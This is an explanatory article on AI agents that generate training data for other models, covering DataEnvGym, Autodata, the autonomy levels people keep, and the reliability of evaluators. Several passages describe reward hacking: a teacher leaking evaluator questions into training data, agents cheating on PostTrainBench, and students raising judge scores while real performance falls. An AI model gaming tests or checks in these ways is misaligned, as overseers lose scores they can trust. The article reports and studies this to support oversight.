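# AI agents that generate training data to improve other models, and how people can oversee them

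## The four parts of the loop, and what it means to close it

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, then post-train it to be a useful assistant. Much of post-training consists of testing the model, finding something it does badly and training it further on examples meant to fix that weakness. Researchers have begun handing this work to AI agents, which are language models running inside a program that lets them use tools, look at the results and continue until a task is done.

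*DataEnvGym* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes how laborious the loop is when done by hand. People read a model's test results and try to work out what it lacks. Relying mostly on intuition and rules of thumb, they write or buy data that might help. They then train the model on it, test the new version and revise the data. Language models took over some of the writing fairly early, but people still had to interpret the test results and tell the models what to write.

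Khan and colleagues describe the loop in formulas and divide it into four parts. The data generation policy uses test results to plan what data to make, and the data generation engine turns the plan into training examples. The trainer updates the model being trained, called the student, on those examples. The evaluator then tests the updated student and sends the results back to the policy. The policy and the engine together make up the teacher, and a single language model can do both jobs.

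### One round with an invented student

Suppose a small model, the student, is bad at adding whole numbers (the model and its scores are made up). The evaluator tests it on 200 sums. It gets 96 of the 100 without carries right, but only 41 of the 100 with carries. For example, it answers 478 + 356 with 724 instead of 834. The policy goes through the errors and finds that in most of them the student added each column correctly but dropped the carried 1. So it plans 1,000 new problems: 700 with carries, worked out column by column, and 300 without, so that the student doesn't get worse at those. The engine writes them. A calculator program recomputes every sum and throws out 30 with wrong answers, and the trainer uses the other 970. On 200 fresh sums, the student gets 95 of the 100 without carries right and 78 of the 100 with carries. Most of the remaining errors are in sums like 597 + 405,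 where one carry causes another, so the policy plans the second round around those.

A round like this can easily be wasted at the planning step. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026), which presents a loop for training tool-using agents, points out that even valid data may teach a student little if it misses the student's weak spots. A thousand correct sums with no carrying would have passed the calculator's check but barely improved the student.

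The trainer here would probably use supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make it more likely to produce the worked answers in the data. Reinforcement learning doesn't require worked answers. The student attempts a problem several times, something scores the attempts, and the trainer makes the better ones more likely. The teacher then needs to supply only problems and a way to score the attempts.

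The 970 sums are synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produced. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), such data has gone from a niche technique to a core part of training, though it tends to lack variety and to carry over the generating model's errors. Each saved version of the student is a checkpoint. Some loops continue training from the latest checkpoint, while others restart from the first one every round with better data, so that mistakes from early rounds do not stay in the weights.

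A teacher also needs a harness, the code around the language model that assembles its prompts, calls its tools, keeps its memory and decides when to run it again. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness can improve while the model's weights stay unchanged.

After a few rounds, the evaluator's questions are no longer a fair test, because the policy has been planning data around them. The loop therefore needs a held-out test, a set of questions kept out of both the training data and the feedback. Keeping them out is hard. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that the model that writes the data may have memorised published benchmarks in its own pretraining and can reproduce or closely paraphrase them in its new examples. A filter for exact copies will miss the paraphrases.

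That kind of leak can happen by accident. Reward hacking means raising the measured score in a way that defeats its purpose, whether or not anything like intent is behind it. If the arithmetic teacher found the evaluator's questions on disk and put them in the training data with their answers, the student's score would rise sharply, but the student would have learned only those 200 sums. Agents have cheated on PostTrainBench, a test in which they run the whole post-training process.

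### Which decisions people keep

Every round involves decisions that a person can keep or hand over, and each can go separately.

| Decision | If a person keeps it | If the agent takes it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | A researcher decides that the student should learn to add | The agent picks the skill worth teaching |
| The plan | A researcher reads the errors and orders 700 problems with carries | The agent diagnoses the errors and sets the mix |
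| Each datapoint | Someone writes, edits or approves every sum | A model writes the sums, a program filters them, and nobody reads most of them |
| The training settings | A researcher fixes the method, the amount of training and the starting checkpoint | The agent changes them between rounds |
| The evaluator | A researcher writes the test and the scoring rules | The agent writes questions or changes how they score |
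| Use of the result | Someone decides whether the new checkpoint replaces the old one | The new checkpoint goes into use on the strength of its score |

In the loosest sense, a loop is closed once it runs without a person choosing each datapoint. This definition leaves five of these decisions open. Some pipelines aren't closed even in this sense. In WANLI, a 2022 dataset that van Duijn and colleagues describe, a model proposes difficult language examples and human annotators filter and relabel them.

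Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use the word more strictly. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, they call a loop closed only if the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the work they found belongs instead to a middle category, "human-on-the-loop", where an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the outcomes and decide on deployment. They classify loops by who validates an improvement and take the objective as given, deliberately leaving out the first row of the table. Two loops with the same label can therefore differ a great deal in how much people still control.

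*VidUEU-Agent* (2026) is an example of a partly closed loop. Its agent prepares training data for BAGEL, a model that handles images and text. Each round, the agent sees the training curves, the benchmark scores, the current data mix and a compressed record of earlier rounds. It then sets new target proportions for the capabilities, subject areas and task types in the data. The system generates more samples for categories that are short and removes samples from those over quota. The agent thus controls the plan and the datapoints. But the training settings are fixed, since every round uses 30,000 samples, one pass over the data and the same starting checkpoint, and people can add the results of their own audits to the feedback.

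*ZGCM-1* (2026) divides the work more finely, into 11 kinds of task. It describes a 7-billion-parameter model that the Zhongguancun Academy built using agents throughout development. Nine core contributors then rated the agents' autonomy in each kind of task on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 2 the AI carries out procedures that people specify. At level 3 it runs routine work but needs human approval for consequential decisions, and at level 4 it plans and iterates by itself within goals that people set. The team put two kinds of task at level 4, running and monitoring experiments and the engineering work of deployment. It put two at level 2, designing the model's architecture and designing its learning algorithm, and the other seven at level 3. Only one of the 99 individual ratings was a 5. The contributors were assessing their own workflow from impressions, so the exact levels deserve little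 weight, but the ratings clearly differ between tasks, and the team concluded that autonomy is "better described per task than as a single maturity level".

People and models can divide the work within a single row of the table. For the team's in-house test suite, language models drafted questions and scoring programs, and researchers defined what each part should measure and approved every item. The scoring then ran without human involvement.

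The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes a similar split across the industry in its *Technical primer* from November 2026. Agents write and run code and carry out experiments, while people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which people no longer do those tasks either.

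### Separate teachers and self-teaching models

It also matters whether the teacher changes. In the simplest arrangement, a fixed teacher, usually a stronger model, improves a separate student. The student can learn things it could not have found out alone, but it also picks up the teacher's mistakes. Van Duijn and colleagues cite experiments in which small students learned more from the short reasoning of a weaker teacher than from the long reasoning of a top model, so a stronger teacher is not always better. Because the teacher stays the same, a good round does not improve the teaching in the next round.

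When a model teaches itself, it produces candidate answers, keeps those that pass some check and trains on them. The improved model then makes the data for the next round, so both gains and errors can compound. Because no stronger model supplies new information, the check has to supply it. *Autodata* (2026) describes a mixed case: an agent that makes data for another model and whose own harness can be optimised to make better data.

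Both arrangements grew out of work from the early 2020s. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started with 175 tasks written by people and used GPT-3 to expand them into about 52,000 instructions, with simple rules to filter out duplicates and obvious failures. Training GPT-3 on the result raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks by 33 points, even though an expert who checked 200 samples found only 54% of them valid in every respect. The student's test results were not used to change the data. Earlier that year, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had introduced a repeating loop in which a model wrote out its reasoning on questions with known answers, trained on the reasoning that led to the right answer, and tried again. On sums of up to five digits it reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, against 76.3% for a model trained on bare answers. The basic version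 stalled on problems the model never solved, since these produced nothing to train on, so the researchers gave the model the correct answer as a hint and had it reason backwards. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) then had the student do the scoring as well. Llama 2 70B wrote answers, graded them out of five and trained on its own preferences, while a separate, fixed model supplied the new prompts. Over three iterations its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.94% to 20.44%, but it did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning.

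### How much an evaluator's score is worth

STaR had an answer key and the self-rewarding model had only its own opinion. Chen and colleagues arrange such signals in a ranking, from the most reliable to the least:

- Formal checkers, such as programs that verify every step of a mathematical proof. They accept only valid proofs, by construction.
- Running code. Tests and compilers are reliable but incomplete, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tested.
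- Learned judges. These are either reward models, trained to predict which answers people prefer, or language models with instructions to grade. The survey cites agreement of around 80% between language-model judges and people, along with biases towards longer answers and towards the judge's own writing.
- A model's view of its own work, for example how confident it is or how often its repeated attempts agree.

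The reliable signals at the top cover few tasks. For example, a calculator can check any sum but not an essay. The signals at the bottom apply to almost anything and are easy to get.

The survey's main argument is that the self-improvement researchers have demonstrated follows this ranking, because every such loop replaces human judgement with some signal, and the student learns whatever that signal rewards, including mistakes. If one model both writes and grades, it is likely to miss the same errors in both roles. Chen and colleagues cite a study of self-rewarding training in which rewards tied to the model's confidence reinforced the errors it was most confident about. They also cite Mirror Loop, an experiment in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount that changed from round to round fell by 55%, but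 adding a single verification step in the third round made it rise again. However, that experiment involved no training, and how much a text changes is at best a rough guide to whether it improves.

The survey describes the link as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law, and it includes exceptions in both directions. In one study of training on code, performance rose and then collapsed, sometimes to nearly zero, even though the reward came from a real pass-or-fail check. Another method improved models in mathematics, science and coding with no answer key, using only the model's own screening of its solutions. The pattern may also partly reflect where people have looked, since mathematics and code have both the best checkers and a great deal of research effort. A strong signal probably raises the limit on what a loop can achieve, but it doesn't guarantee that any given loop will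 reach that limit.

None of the signals in the ranking shows whether the loop has the right goal. Chen and colleagues use the term "frame lock-in" for the resulting failure, in which a loop can be honest, stable and well grounded while optimising something that is no longer worth optimising. For example, the arithmetic student could reach 100% on addition when its users needed multiplication, and every score inside the loop would still be excellent.

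## DataEnvGym: the loop built as a test environment

Khan and colleagues at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill built DataEnvGym in 2024 and presented it in April 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They split the loop into four parts so that they could swap one at a time and measure the difference. In reinforcement learning, a "gym" is a collection of simulated environments, often games, in which researchers can test many agents under the same conditions. The agent is usually the player, but in DataEnvGym it is the teacher. The student is part of the environment, and the teacher's reward is the student's performance.

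Some of the group had already used a language model to redesign simple games so that small game-playing agents would learn particular skills. Mathematics, programming and questions about images have no game to redesign, so in DataEnvGym the teacher has to write the training examples itself.

### One round in four formulas

The letter t numbers the rounds, and the state, s_t, is a record of how the student performs at the start of round t. Four steps follow from it:

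- `p_t ~ π(p_t | s_t)`. The policy, π, draws a plan p_t given the state s_t. The sign ~ means "drawn from", because a language model can produce different plans from the same test results.
- `d_t = Engine(p_t)`. The engine turns the plan into training data, d_t.
- `m_{t+1} = Train(m_t, d_t)`. The trainer takes the current student, m_t, and the new data, and returns the next version of the student.
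- `s_{t+1} = Eval(m_{t+1})`. The evaluator tests the new student, and its report becomes the next state.

For the student that was learning to add, s_t would be the marked sums and p_t the order for new problems.

None of the four formulas changes the teacher's policy π, so the teacher is fixed. The policies Khan and colleagues tested are either a prompted language model or a set rule. The student's score counts as the teacher's reward, but these policies receive it only as part of the next state.

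### What the teacher sees and what it decides

DataEnvGym comes with three environments, which impose different amounts of structure on the teacher.

In the Open-Ended environment, the state is a plain list of the student's marked answers. The policy must infer from this list what data would help the student, then specify every datapoint. For questions about images, the teacher model's prompt includes a question, the student's wrong answer and the correct answer. The model first writes a short guess at the weak skill, then describes new images and writes questions and answers to go with them. The engine does little more than format the examples and have an image generator draw the pictures.

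The Skill-List environment sorts the student's answers by skill and reports a score for each skill. The policy still specifies every datapoint, but it now has scores showing which kinds of question the student gets wrong most often. A language model finds the skills by first naming the main skill that each question requires, then grouping similar names into categories that do not overlap. This produced 12 skills for mathematics, 13 for questions about images and 15 for programming, with names such as "Calculus and Optimization" and "Material Identification and Comparison". A person can also supply the list of skills.

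In the Skill-Tree environment, each skill is the root of a tree whose branches are subskills. For each tree, the policy chooses either to "explore", which adds subskills, or to "exploit", which changes how much data each existing subskill gets. The engine then writes the examples, so the policy no longer specifies datapoints.

### Growing and filling an algebra tree

The tree for "Algebra" starts as a single node. If the policy chooses to explore, the engine gives a language model the skill's name and its list of existing subskills, which is still empty, and prompts it for new, distinct algebra subskills. The model might return "Solving Linear Equations" and "Polynomial Factorization", two examples from Khan and colleagues. Each becomes a branch with a name, a data allocation of zero and a place for the student's score.

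Next, the policy selects the exploit action and sets both allocations to 50 problems (the numbers in this example are made up). The engine prompts the language model to write 50 problems on each subskill, with worked solutions and final answers, and includes the problems the model has already written. After training, the evaluator measures the student's accuracy at 60% on linear equations but only 20% on factorisation. A person looking at this tree would probably request more factorisation problems.

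The policy in the experiments follows a fixed rule. It alternates between exploring and exploiting until the tree has a set number of subskills, and during this phase its exploit steps only reset the allocations to zero. After that it only exploits, adding a limited amount of data at a time until every subskill has reached the same cap. As described, the rule doesn't use the student's scores, although they are available in the state. A more sophisticated policy could use the same two actions to target the student's weaknesses.

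### The students and their scores

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4o as the main teacher model throughout, with SDXL-Turbo generating images for the visual questions. The students were much smaller models. PaliGemma 3B answered everyday questions about images from the GQA benchmark, Gemma 2 2B solved competition problems from MATH, and Llama 3 8B wrote programs for LiveCodeBench. The trainer used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

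The researchers looked for student models that could do the task but still had room to improve, so the gains come from fairly favourable cases. They ruled out Llama 3 8B for mathematics because it had already received so much mathematical training that more was unlikely to help, whichever teacher chose the data.

The researchers ran each environment with two kinds of policy, one that received the student's results and one that did not. In Open-Ended and Skill-List, the policy without the results received random training examples instead of the student's errors, so its input still showed what the task looked like. These two environments are identical without the results, so they share a row below. All scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

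| | GQA | MATH | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 44.18 | 15.78 | 16.50 |
| Open-Ended or Skill-List, without results | 43.48 | 19.78 | 16.50 |
| Open-Ended, with results | 47.90 | 23.44 | 18.91 |
| Skill-List, with results | 48.18 | 19.48 | 18.25 |
| Skill-Tree, without results | 49.53 | 17.15 | 16.50 |
| Skill-Tree, with results | 49.76 | 18.90 | 17.75 |

With the results, the average gain over the three environments was 4.43 percentage points on GQA, 4.82 on MATH and 1.80 on LiveCodeBench.

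Gains were much larger on two further benchmarks, but the researchers ran these only in Open-Ended and Skill-List, and each gain is an average of four measures. On NaturalBench, a set of difficult questions about images, PaliGemma gained about 15.2 points. On the strictest measure, which tests consistency across related questions, it started at zero and reached 6% at best. On MnMs, where a model has to plan which software tools to use, Llama 3 8B gained about 20.8 points.

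All of these scores are now out of date, though the comparisons between teachers are less so. Gemma reached 23.44% on MATH after the most successful teaching in DataEnvGym. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) reports 44.0% and 55.8% for two other small models before any extra training. The two test set-ups may differ, but hardly by enough to explain such a gap.

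### Whether the student's results help the teacher

Averaged over GQA, MATH and LiveCodeBench, teacher policies that saw the student's results beat those that didn't by 3.5 points in Open-Ended, 2.05 in Skill-List and 1.08 in Skill-Tree. Khan and colleagues conclude that this feedback is key to generating useful data. If teachers did just as well without it, there would be little reason to use a loop, since generating all the data at once would be simpler.

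The Open-Ended comparison is the strongest evidence that showing the policy the student's results helps. The student scored higher on all three tasks when the policy saw those results. Without them, it got slightly worse at GQA and did not improve on LiveCodeBench. The Skill-List results are less consistent, since on MATH the student scored higher when the policy did not see its results (19.78 against 19.48).

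The Skill-Tree figure is weak evidence about feedback. The policy "with results" followed the fixed rule, and the policy "without results" chose between explore and exploit at random, so the 1.08-point difference mostly reflects the benefit of a fixed schedule over a random one. That benefit was small on GQA, where the random policy gained 5.35 points and the fixed one 5.58. Spreading the data over a range of named subskills seems to have been enough to produce most of the gain.

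Small differences in the table deserve little attention. DataEnvGym reports one score per setting, with no error ranges. The GQA test has roughly 500 questions, so a score near 50% would typically shift by about two points with a different random draw of questions. For MATH, which has 5,000 test questions, the shift would be a bit over half a point. Neither figure includes variation from repeating the training.

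The two additional benchmarks also differ in how much access to the results helped the teacher. On NaturalBench, the teacher achieved an average gain of only 3.78 points without the results, against 16.41 and 14.03 with them. On MnMs, it achieved 16.86 without them, against 19.99 and 21.64 with them, so most of that improvement came from training on examples of the task. The MnMs gap may be even smaller, because on one of the four measures, the score reported for the teacher without the results implies a gain six points larger than the one used in the average.

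Later experiments with tighter controls support the main conclusion. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared data generated in rounds, guided by the student's current state, with data generated all at once. The experiments used four small students and four sets of mathematical and logical problems. For the same number of generated examples, or the same spending on the teacher, the guided data produced better students.

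DataEnvGym also compares several ways of choosing which examples the teacher should imitate when it writes new ones. A simple measure of how uncertain the student was about its own answer worked at least as well as having a language model grade the answers, and often better. A teacher may therefore need to know where the student struggles, but not need a detailed analysis of its mistakes.

*Trace2World* (2026) isolates the effect of student feedback in reinforcement learning, with a student that learns to operate apps. The researchers trained separate copies of one checkpoint for 20 iterations each, on tasks that the same generator made with or without feedback from the student. A task is useful in this kind of training only if some attempts go better than others. In two batches, 76.8% and 75.3% of the tasks made with feedback met this condition, against 47.9% and 44.0% of those made without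 it. The final difference in success rate was 4.2 points, close to the Open-Ended result in DataEnvGym despite the different task and training method.

### How the gains build up over rounds

Most students in DataEnvGym improved over several rounds and then levelled off. The researchers stopped a run when the score had not risen for several rounds and kept the student from the best round. On MATH, the Open-Ended teacher needed ten rounds but only 752 datapoints to produce its best student. The Skill-Tree teacher took 20 steps and about 2,800 datapoints, and achieved less than half the gain. On GQA, the two teachers used about 3,000 datapoints each and Skill-Tree did better, so the number of datapoints alone does not explain the results.

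Repeating old examples instead of adding new ones did not help either. Khan and colleagues trained a student on between 10% and 20% of the data from an Open-Ended run, training for longer to make up the difference. This student ended up worse on all three tasks than before any teaching. On MATH, for example, its score fell from 15.78% to 13.98%.

The researchers also tested the student on each round's data before it trained on that data. Its accuracy rose unevenly over the rounds. They take this as a sign that the teacher kept to a consistent kind of problem that the student was gradually mastering. The rise also suggests that the teacher did not make its problems harder as fast as the student improved. In *Trace2World*, by contrast, feedback made the new tasks harder for the student.

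Difficulty also mattered within a run. In Skill-Tree, Gemma's gains on MATH were largest for skills with a difficulty of about 3.5 on the benchmark's scale from 1 to 5. Performance on "Calculus and Optimization", at the hard end, hardly changed, and performance on trigonometry, one of the easier skills, got worse. Common skills generally gained more than rare ones. The researchers suggest that the student had little left to learn from easy problems, while the hardest may have been too difficult for the student to learn from or for the teacher to write well.

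### Which questions gave feedback and which gave the final score

These gains are trustworthy only to the extent that the questions used inside the loop were kept separate from those in the final test. For GQA, Khan and colleagues drew the two sets from different parts of the benchmark. For LiveCodeBench, they used the whole first release as the final test and the 100 problems added in the second release for validation, the checks during a run that decide which student to keep. A hundred problems is a small validation set, since each one changes the score by a full percentage point.

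The problem is with MATH, where DataEnvGym drew its validation questions from the official test set, 50 from each group of questions by level and topic, and then used the official test set for the final score. At the least, questions that counted in the final score helped to pick the best round. It's unclear whether the teacher also planned its data around those questions. In one passage, the feedback comes from the benchmarks' training questions, but in another, the system attaches skills to the student's answers on the validation set. The teacher may therefore also have seen some of the test questions with their correct answers and written practice problems to match.

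This makes the 7.66-point gain on MATH, the largest in the table, hard to trust. The evidence still favors feedback without MATH, since the Open-Ended policy with the results keeps an average advantage of 3.4 points. If the teacher did see test questions, this did not help much in Skill-List, where the policy with the results scored below the one without them.

DataEnvGym could easily have separated the questions used to find the student's weaknesses from those used for the final score. He and colleagues did this with the same MATH test set, using 1,000 questions to find weaknesses and 4,000 for the final score. In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) credit DataEnvGym with diagnosing weaknesses and revising the data from feedback, but list it among the benchmarks that do not enforce a separation between training and evaluation data.

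### Skills as a way for people to steer

Human developers usually think in terms of skills when they decide where to add data. Khan and colleagues argue that organising the teacher by skill too gives people three advantages. People can follow what the teacher is doing, because its reports show which skills get data and which improve. They can steer it by naming the skills it should teach. They can also replace it for a round or longer, since a person can fill in a list of subskills and amounts as well as an agent can.

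The experiments give some support for steering. On GQA, the researchers replaced Skill-List's automatic skill labels with the dataset's human-annotated ones and changed nothing else. The gain rose from 4.00 to 8.84 points, the best GQA result in any environment. MATH has no human labels, so they ran the automatic method on the test questions to approximate an ideal list. This list produced a gain of 3.74 points. The ordinary list gained 2.47 points in that comparison but 3.70 in the main results, so it is unclear whether the better list helped at all. The GQA result shows that a good list from people is valuable, but nobody read the reports and intervened during a run in either case, so the experiments don't show how well a person could steer the loop from round to round.

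How much a person can read also depends on the environment. In Skill-List, the report on the student is organised by skill, but the policy can still write any datapoints, so a person would have to read them to know what it had taught. Skill-Tree is the only environment where the plan itself is a short list of skill names and amounts of data. Even there, the problems under "Polynomial Factorization" could be repetitive or wrong, and the tree would not show it.

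The skill names can also be misleading. DataEnvGym labels a question by the main skill it requires, but a student can fail a calculus problem because of a slip in basic algebra. The report would then show a weakness in calculus, and a person who trusted it would request the wrong training data. He et al. instead have the teacher read the student's working and note which skills were missing. They found that models with extensive training on MATH still struggled with basic operations such as simple algebra, and that the missing skills were not necessarily the most common ones in the training questions. A report of these missing skills would also be a better guide for a person.

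The effect of structure on performance varied greatly between tasks. With GPT-4o as the teacher, the average gain over the three main tasks was 4.60 points in Open-Ended, 3.15 in Skill-List and 3.32 in Skill-Tree. Nearly all of the difference comes from MATH, the task with the doubtful split, where the gains in the structured environments were less than half the Open-Ended gain. On GQA, gains were larger in both structured environments than in Open-Ended, and on MnMs they were larger in Skill-List. Structure can also cost more money. For programming, GPT-4o fees were $2.79 in Open-Ended and $9.68 in Skill-Tree.

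Khan and colleagues suggest that a free teacher can choose to teach what it teaches best, while a teacher with a list has to cover skills it may teach badly. This fits their results after replacing GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The average gain in Open-Ended fell to 0.77 points, but it was 1.75 in Skill-List and 1.81 in Skill-Tree. The weaker model apparently benefited from having part of the planning done for it. If that pattern holds, requiring a readable plan would reduce gains more as teachers improve, though two models from the same company are weak evidence for a trend.

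He et al. provide evidence that a plan organised by skill can compete with one that isn't. They used a list of skills from the same discovery method that DataEnvGym follows, with GPT-4o-mini as the teacher. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 44.0% to 50.2% on MATH after training on new problems aimed at its missing skills, and to 48.8% after training on new problems modelled on questions similar to those it had done poorly on. Qwen2.5 3B rose from 55.8% to 59.4% and 56.4% respectively. Unlike Open-Ended, the comparison method didn't have a language model reason freely about the errors, so the results don't settle which approach is better. Reading the plan is also only one way for people to oversee such a loop.

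### What the system leaves to people

DataEnvGym is a closed loop in the loose sense, because no person chooses or approves individual datapoints. In the Open-Ended and Skill-List environments, the agent also makes the plan. In Skill-Tree, people made most of the plan in advance when they wrote the rule, and the language model only fills in the subskills and problems.

People make the other decisions. They choose the benchmark, which sets the goal, as well as the student, the training method and the test. They also write the prompts and set the limits on rounds and data. The program picks the student with the best validation score, but no model is deployed as a result. Later benchmarks, including RSIBench-Data, also fix most of the training process so that differences in the student's score reflect the agent's choices.

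People also had to step in when the automatically discovered skills did not suit the task. On MnMs, these skills had little connection to the tools that a question required. The researchers redefined a skill as a combination of tools, but this produced far too many skills to cover. After trying several selection methods, they settled on choosing at random from the skills the student was not yet close to mastering.

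*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how data teams check the difficulty and quality of each new task before delivering it. In DataEnvGym, neither the agent nor a person does this. For programming problems, the prompt instructs GPT-4o to propose only problems it can solve, and a separate call writes the solution, but no program tests whether that solution works. The student also doesn't try a new problem before training on it to see whether it is too easy or too hard. A bad batch shows up only in the student's next score, after the student has trained on it.

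## Autodata: an agent that rewrites its data until it suits the student

Researchers at Meta built Autodata, a system that tests each question before the student model trains on it. An agent gives a new question to the student and to a much larger model, checks their scores, and asks for a different question if the student did too well or the larger model did too badly. Meta described the system in a post in April 2026 and in a full paper, *Autodata*, in July.

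Autodata is a general template for agents that make data, study it and revise how they make it. The experiments all use one version, which Meta calls Agentic Self-Instruct. The agent repeats this loop for each question, and the student trains only once, after the data is finished. The agent can therefore fit the data to the student as it was at the start, but can't adjust the data as the student improves.

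### How the agent arrives at a question

The main experiment turns computer science papers into open-ended research questions. A main agent directs a challenger that writes the questions, two solvers that answer them, and a judge that marks the answers. The weak solver is the student, Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The strong solver, from the same family, has 397 billion. Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fills the other roles.

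For each paper, the system goes through these steps:

1. The challenger reads the paper and writes a short context, a question, a reference answer and a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for marking answers.
2. A quality verifier checks that the context doesn't give away the answer, that the question requires reasoning rather than recall, and that the rubric is usable.
3. The weak solver answers three times, seeing only the context and the question. The judge marks each answer against the rubric, criterion by criterion.
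4. If the weak solver's marks are low enough, the strong solver gets three attempts too. Leaving it until then saves computing.
5. If all the marks satisfy the acceptance rule, the main agent keeps the question. If not, it tells the challenger which questions were too easy, which ones the strong solver also failed and which ones the verifier rejected. The challenger then writes an entirely new question from a different angle.

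The agent continues until it accepts a question or runs out of steps. Write *w* for the weak solver's average mark and *s* for the strong solver's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent accepts a question only if

`s ≥ 0.65,  w < 0.50  and  s − w ≥ 0.20`.

The limit on *w* leaves the student something to learn. The limit on *s* removes questions that may be impossible or badly written, since even a strong model fails them. Suppose the student averages 0.46 on a question and the strong solver 0.77. Both scores are within their limits and the gap is 0.31, so the question passes. Scores of 0.48 and 0.66 are also within the limits, but the gap is only 0.18, so the agent rejects the question. The gap condition matters only when the student scores above 0.45, because below that the other two conditions already guarantee a large enough gap.

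The agent may not have applied exactly this rule. The main agent's prompt, which the paper reprints, allows a weak average of up to 0.65 and a strong average as low as 0.60, with the same gap. The April post on *Autodata* also gives these looser limits. Some accepted questions may therefore have been easier for the student than the stated rule permits.

### What 10,000 papers produced

The agent produced about 2,800 accepted questions from more than 10,000 papers. The quality verifier then checked them one last time and removed more than half, leaving 1,300 for training. It had already checked these questions inside the loop, so its verdicts may be inconsistent, or repeated attempts may eventually produce faulty questions that it misses.

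An accepted question took 6.59 rounds on average. Of the failed rounds the researchers analysed, 80% failed because the question was too easy for the student and 13% because even the strong solver couldn't answer it reliably. The first attempt was usually a general question about the paper's main idea. Later questions were about specific algorithm steps, design choices or numerical results.

The researchers compared these questions with ordinary synthetic data, which Kimi wrote in a single pass, reasoning step by step but not testing the questions on the solvers. On the ordinary questions, the student averaged 0.677 and the strong solver 0.696, so the questions barely distinguished a small model from one about a hundred times larger. On the agent's questions, the averages were 0.458 and 0.772. Some gap is expected because the agent discards every question without one, and with three attempts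 per solver, some questions could have passed by luck. But when the untrained student later made new attempts at 100 of the agent's questions, it averaged 0.366, so luck can't explain much of the difficulty.

Two copies of the student then trained by reinforcement learning, one on 1,300 ordinary questions and one on 1,300 of the agent's. Kimi marked their answers against the rubrics, and the marks served as rewards. Each test had 100 questions held back from one of the two datasets.

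| Training data | Ordinary questions (easier) | Agent's questions (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| Ordinary synthetic data | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| The agent's data | 0.774 | 0.632 |

The student trained on the agent's data scored higher on both tests. Its lead of 0.132 on the harder test is partly due to those questions resembling its own training data. Its lead of 0.047 on the easier test is stronger evidence for the agent's data, because those questions resemble the other student's training data. These results come from only one run for each dataset and have no error ranges.

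The comparison also keeps the number of examples equal, but not the cost of making them. Each of the agent's rounds could involve six answers from the solvers, plus the marking. Kessler and colleagues repeated their comparison at equal spending, but Meta did not. With the same money, the ordinary method could have produced many more questions or filtered them more strictly.

### Legal questions that were too hard

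Single-pass legal questions, written from court opinions and other public legal documents, were instead often too hard for the student. It averaged only 0.159, and on many questions at least four of its five attempts scored zero. The strong solver averaged 0.717. The fixed rule would have accepted most of these questions because it has no lower limit on the student's average.

Such questions are of little use in GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that Meta used, because it scores each of the student's attempts at a question against the others. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give the formula for how strongly each answer counts:

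`A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ`.

Here R_i is the score of answer *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores for that question. Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and answers with a negative A_i less likely. If eight answers score 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the mean is 0.2, and the student learns from the three answers above it and the four below. If all eight score 0, no answer differs from the mean, so the student learns nothing.

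Meta therefore replaced the thresholds with a judge's decision. The judge, again Kimi, reads the marks from five attempts by the student and three by the strong solver, looks for faults in the rubric, and decides whether the question would be useful for GRPO. If not, it writes a suggestion for the challenger. For example, if every weak answer repeats the same standard phrases, the judge might suggest a question that makes the student apply the legal rule step by step.

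The student's average on the accepted questions rose to 0.283, while the strong solver's hardly changed, at 0.698. The gap between them narrowed from 0.558 to 0.415, whereas in computer science it widened. More important for GRPO, the typical spread of the student's marks on a question rose from 7.93 to 12.63 points out of 100. The judge also rated 52% of the accepted questions highly suitable for training, against 4.8% of the ordinary ones, but this is weak evidence because the same judge decided which questions to accept.

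*What Makes Good Agentic Data?* (2026), a survey of data generation for agents, also treats difficulty as relative to a particular learner. The flexible judge is harder for people to oversee than a fixed threshold, because anyone with the marks can verify that a question met the threshold. To check the judge's decision, a person has to read the question, the rubric and the answers, and form an opinion.

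### One model in nearly every role

In the computer science task, Kimi-K2.6 directs the loop, writes the questions and rubrics, checks their quality, marks the solvers' answers, rewards the student during training and grades the final test. If it misreads a paper, it can write the mistake into the rubric and reward the student for repeating it, and it will then count the mistake as an improvement when it grades the final test.

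Some of this cancels out in the comparison, since both students had the same judge in training and in the test, and a judge that scores all answers too high raises both results. Kimi's influence on which data is selected does not cancel out. If Kimi marks certain kinds of answer unreliably, the loop may select more questions where those errors happen to separate the solvers, and the harder test contains the same kinds of question.

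A student can also learn to score higher with its judge without getting better. Yang and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on rubric marks from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another company graded the students on questions from outside the training set. For a student with 4 billion parameters, the stronger judge's score on science questions peaked at 63.2% but averaged 41.6% late in training, while the training reward averaged 96.2% over the same late period. The training judge's scores alone would not have revealed the decline.

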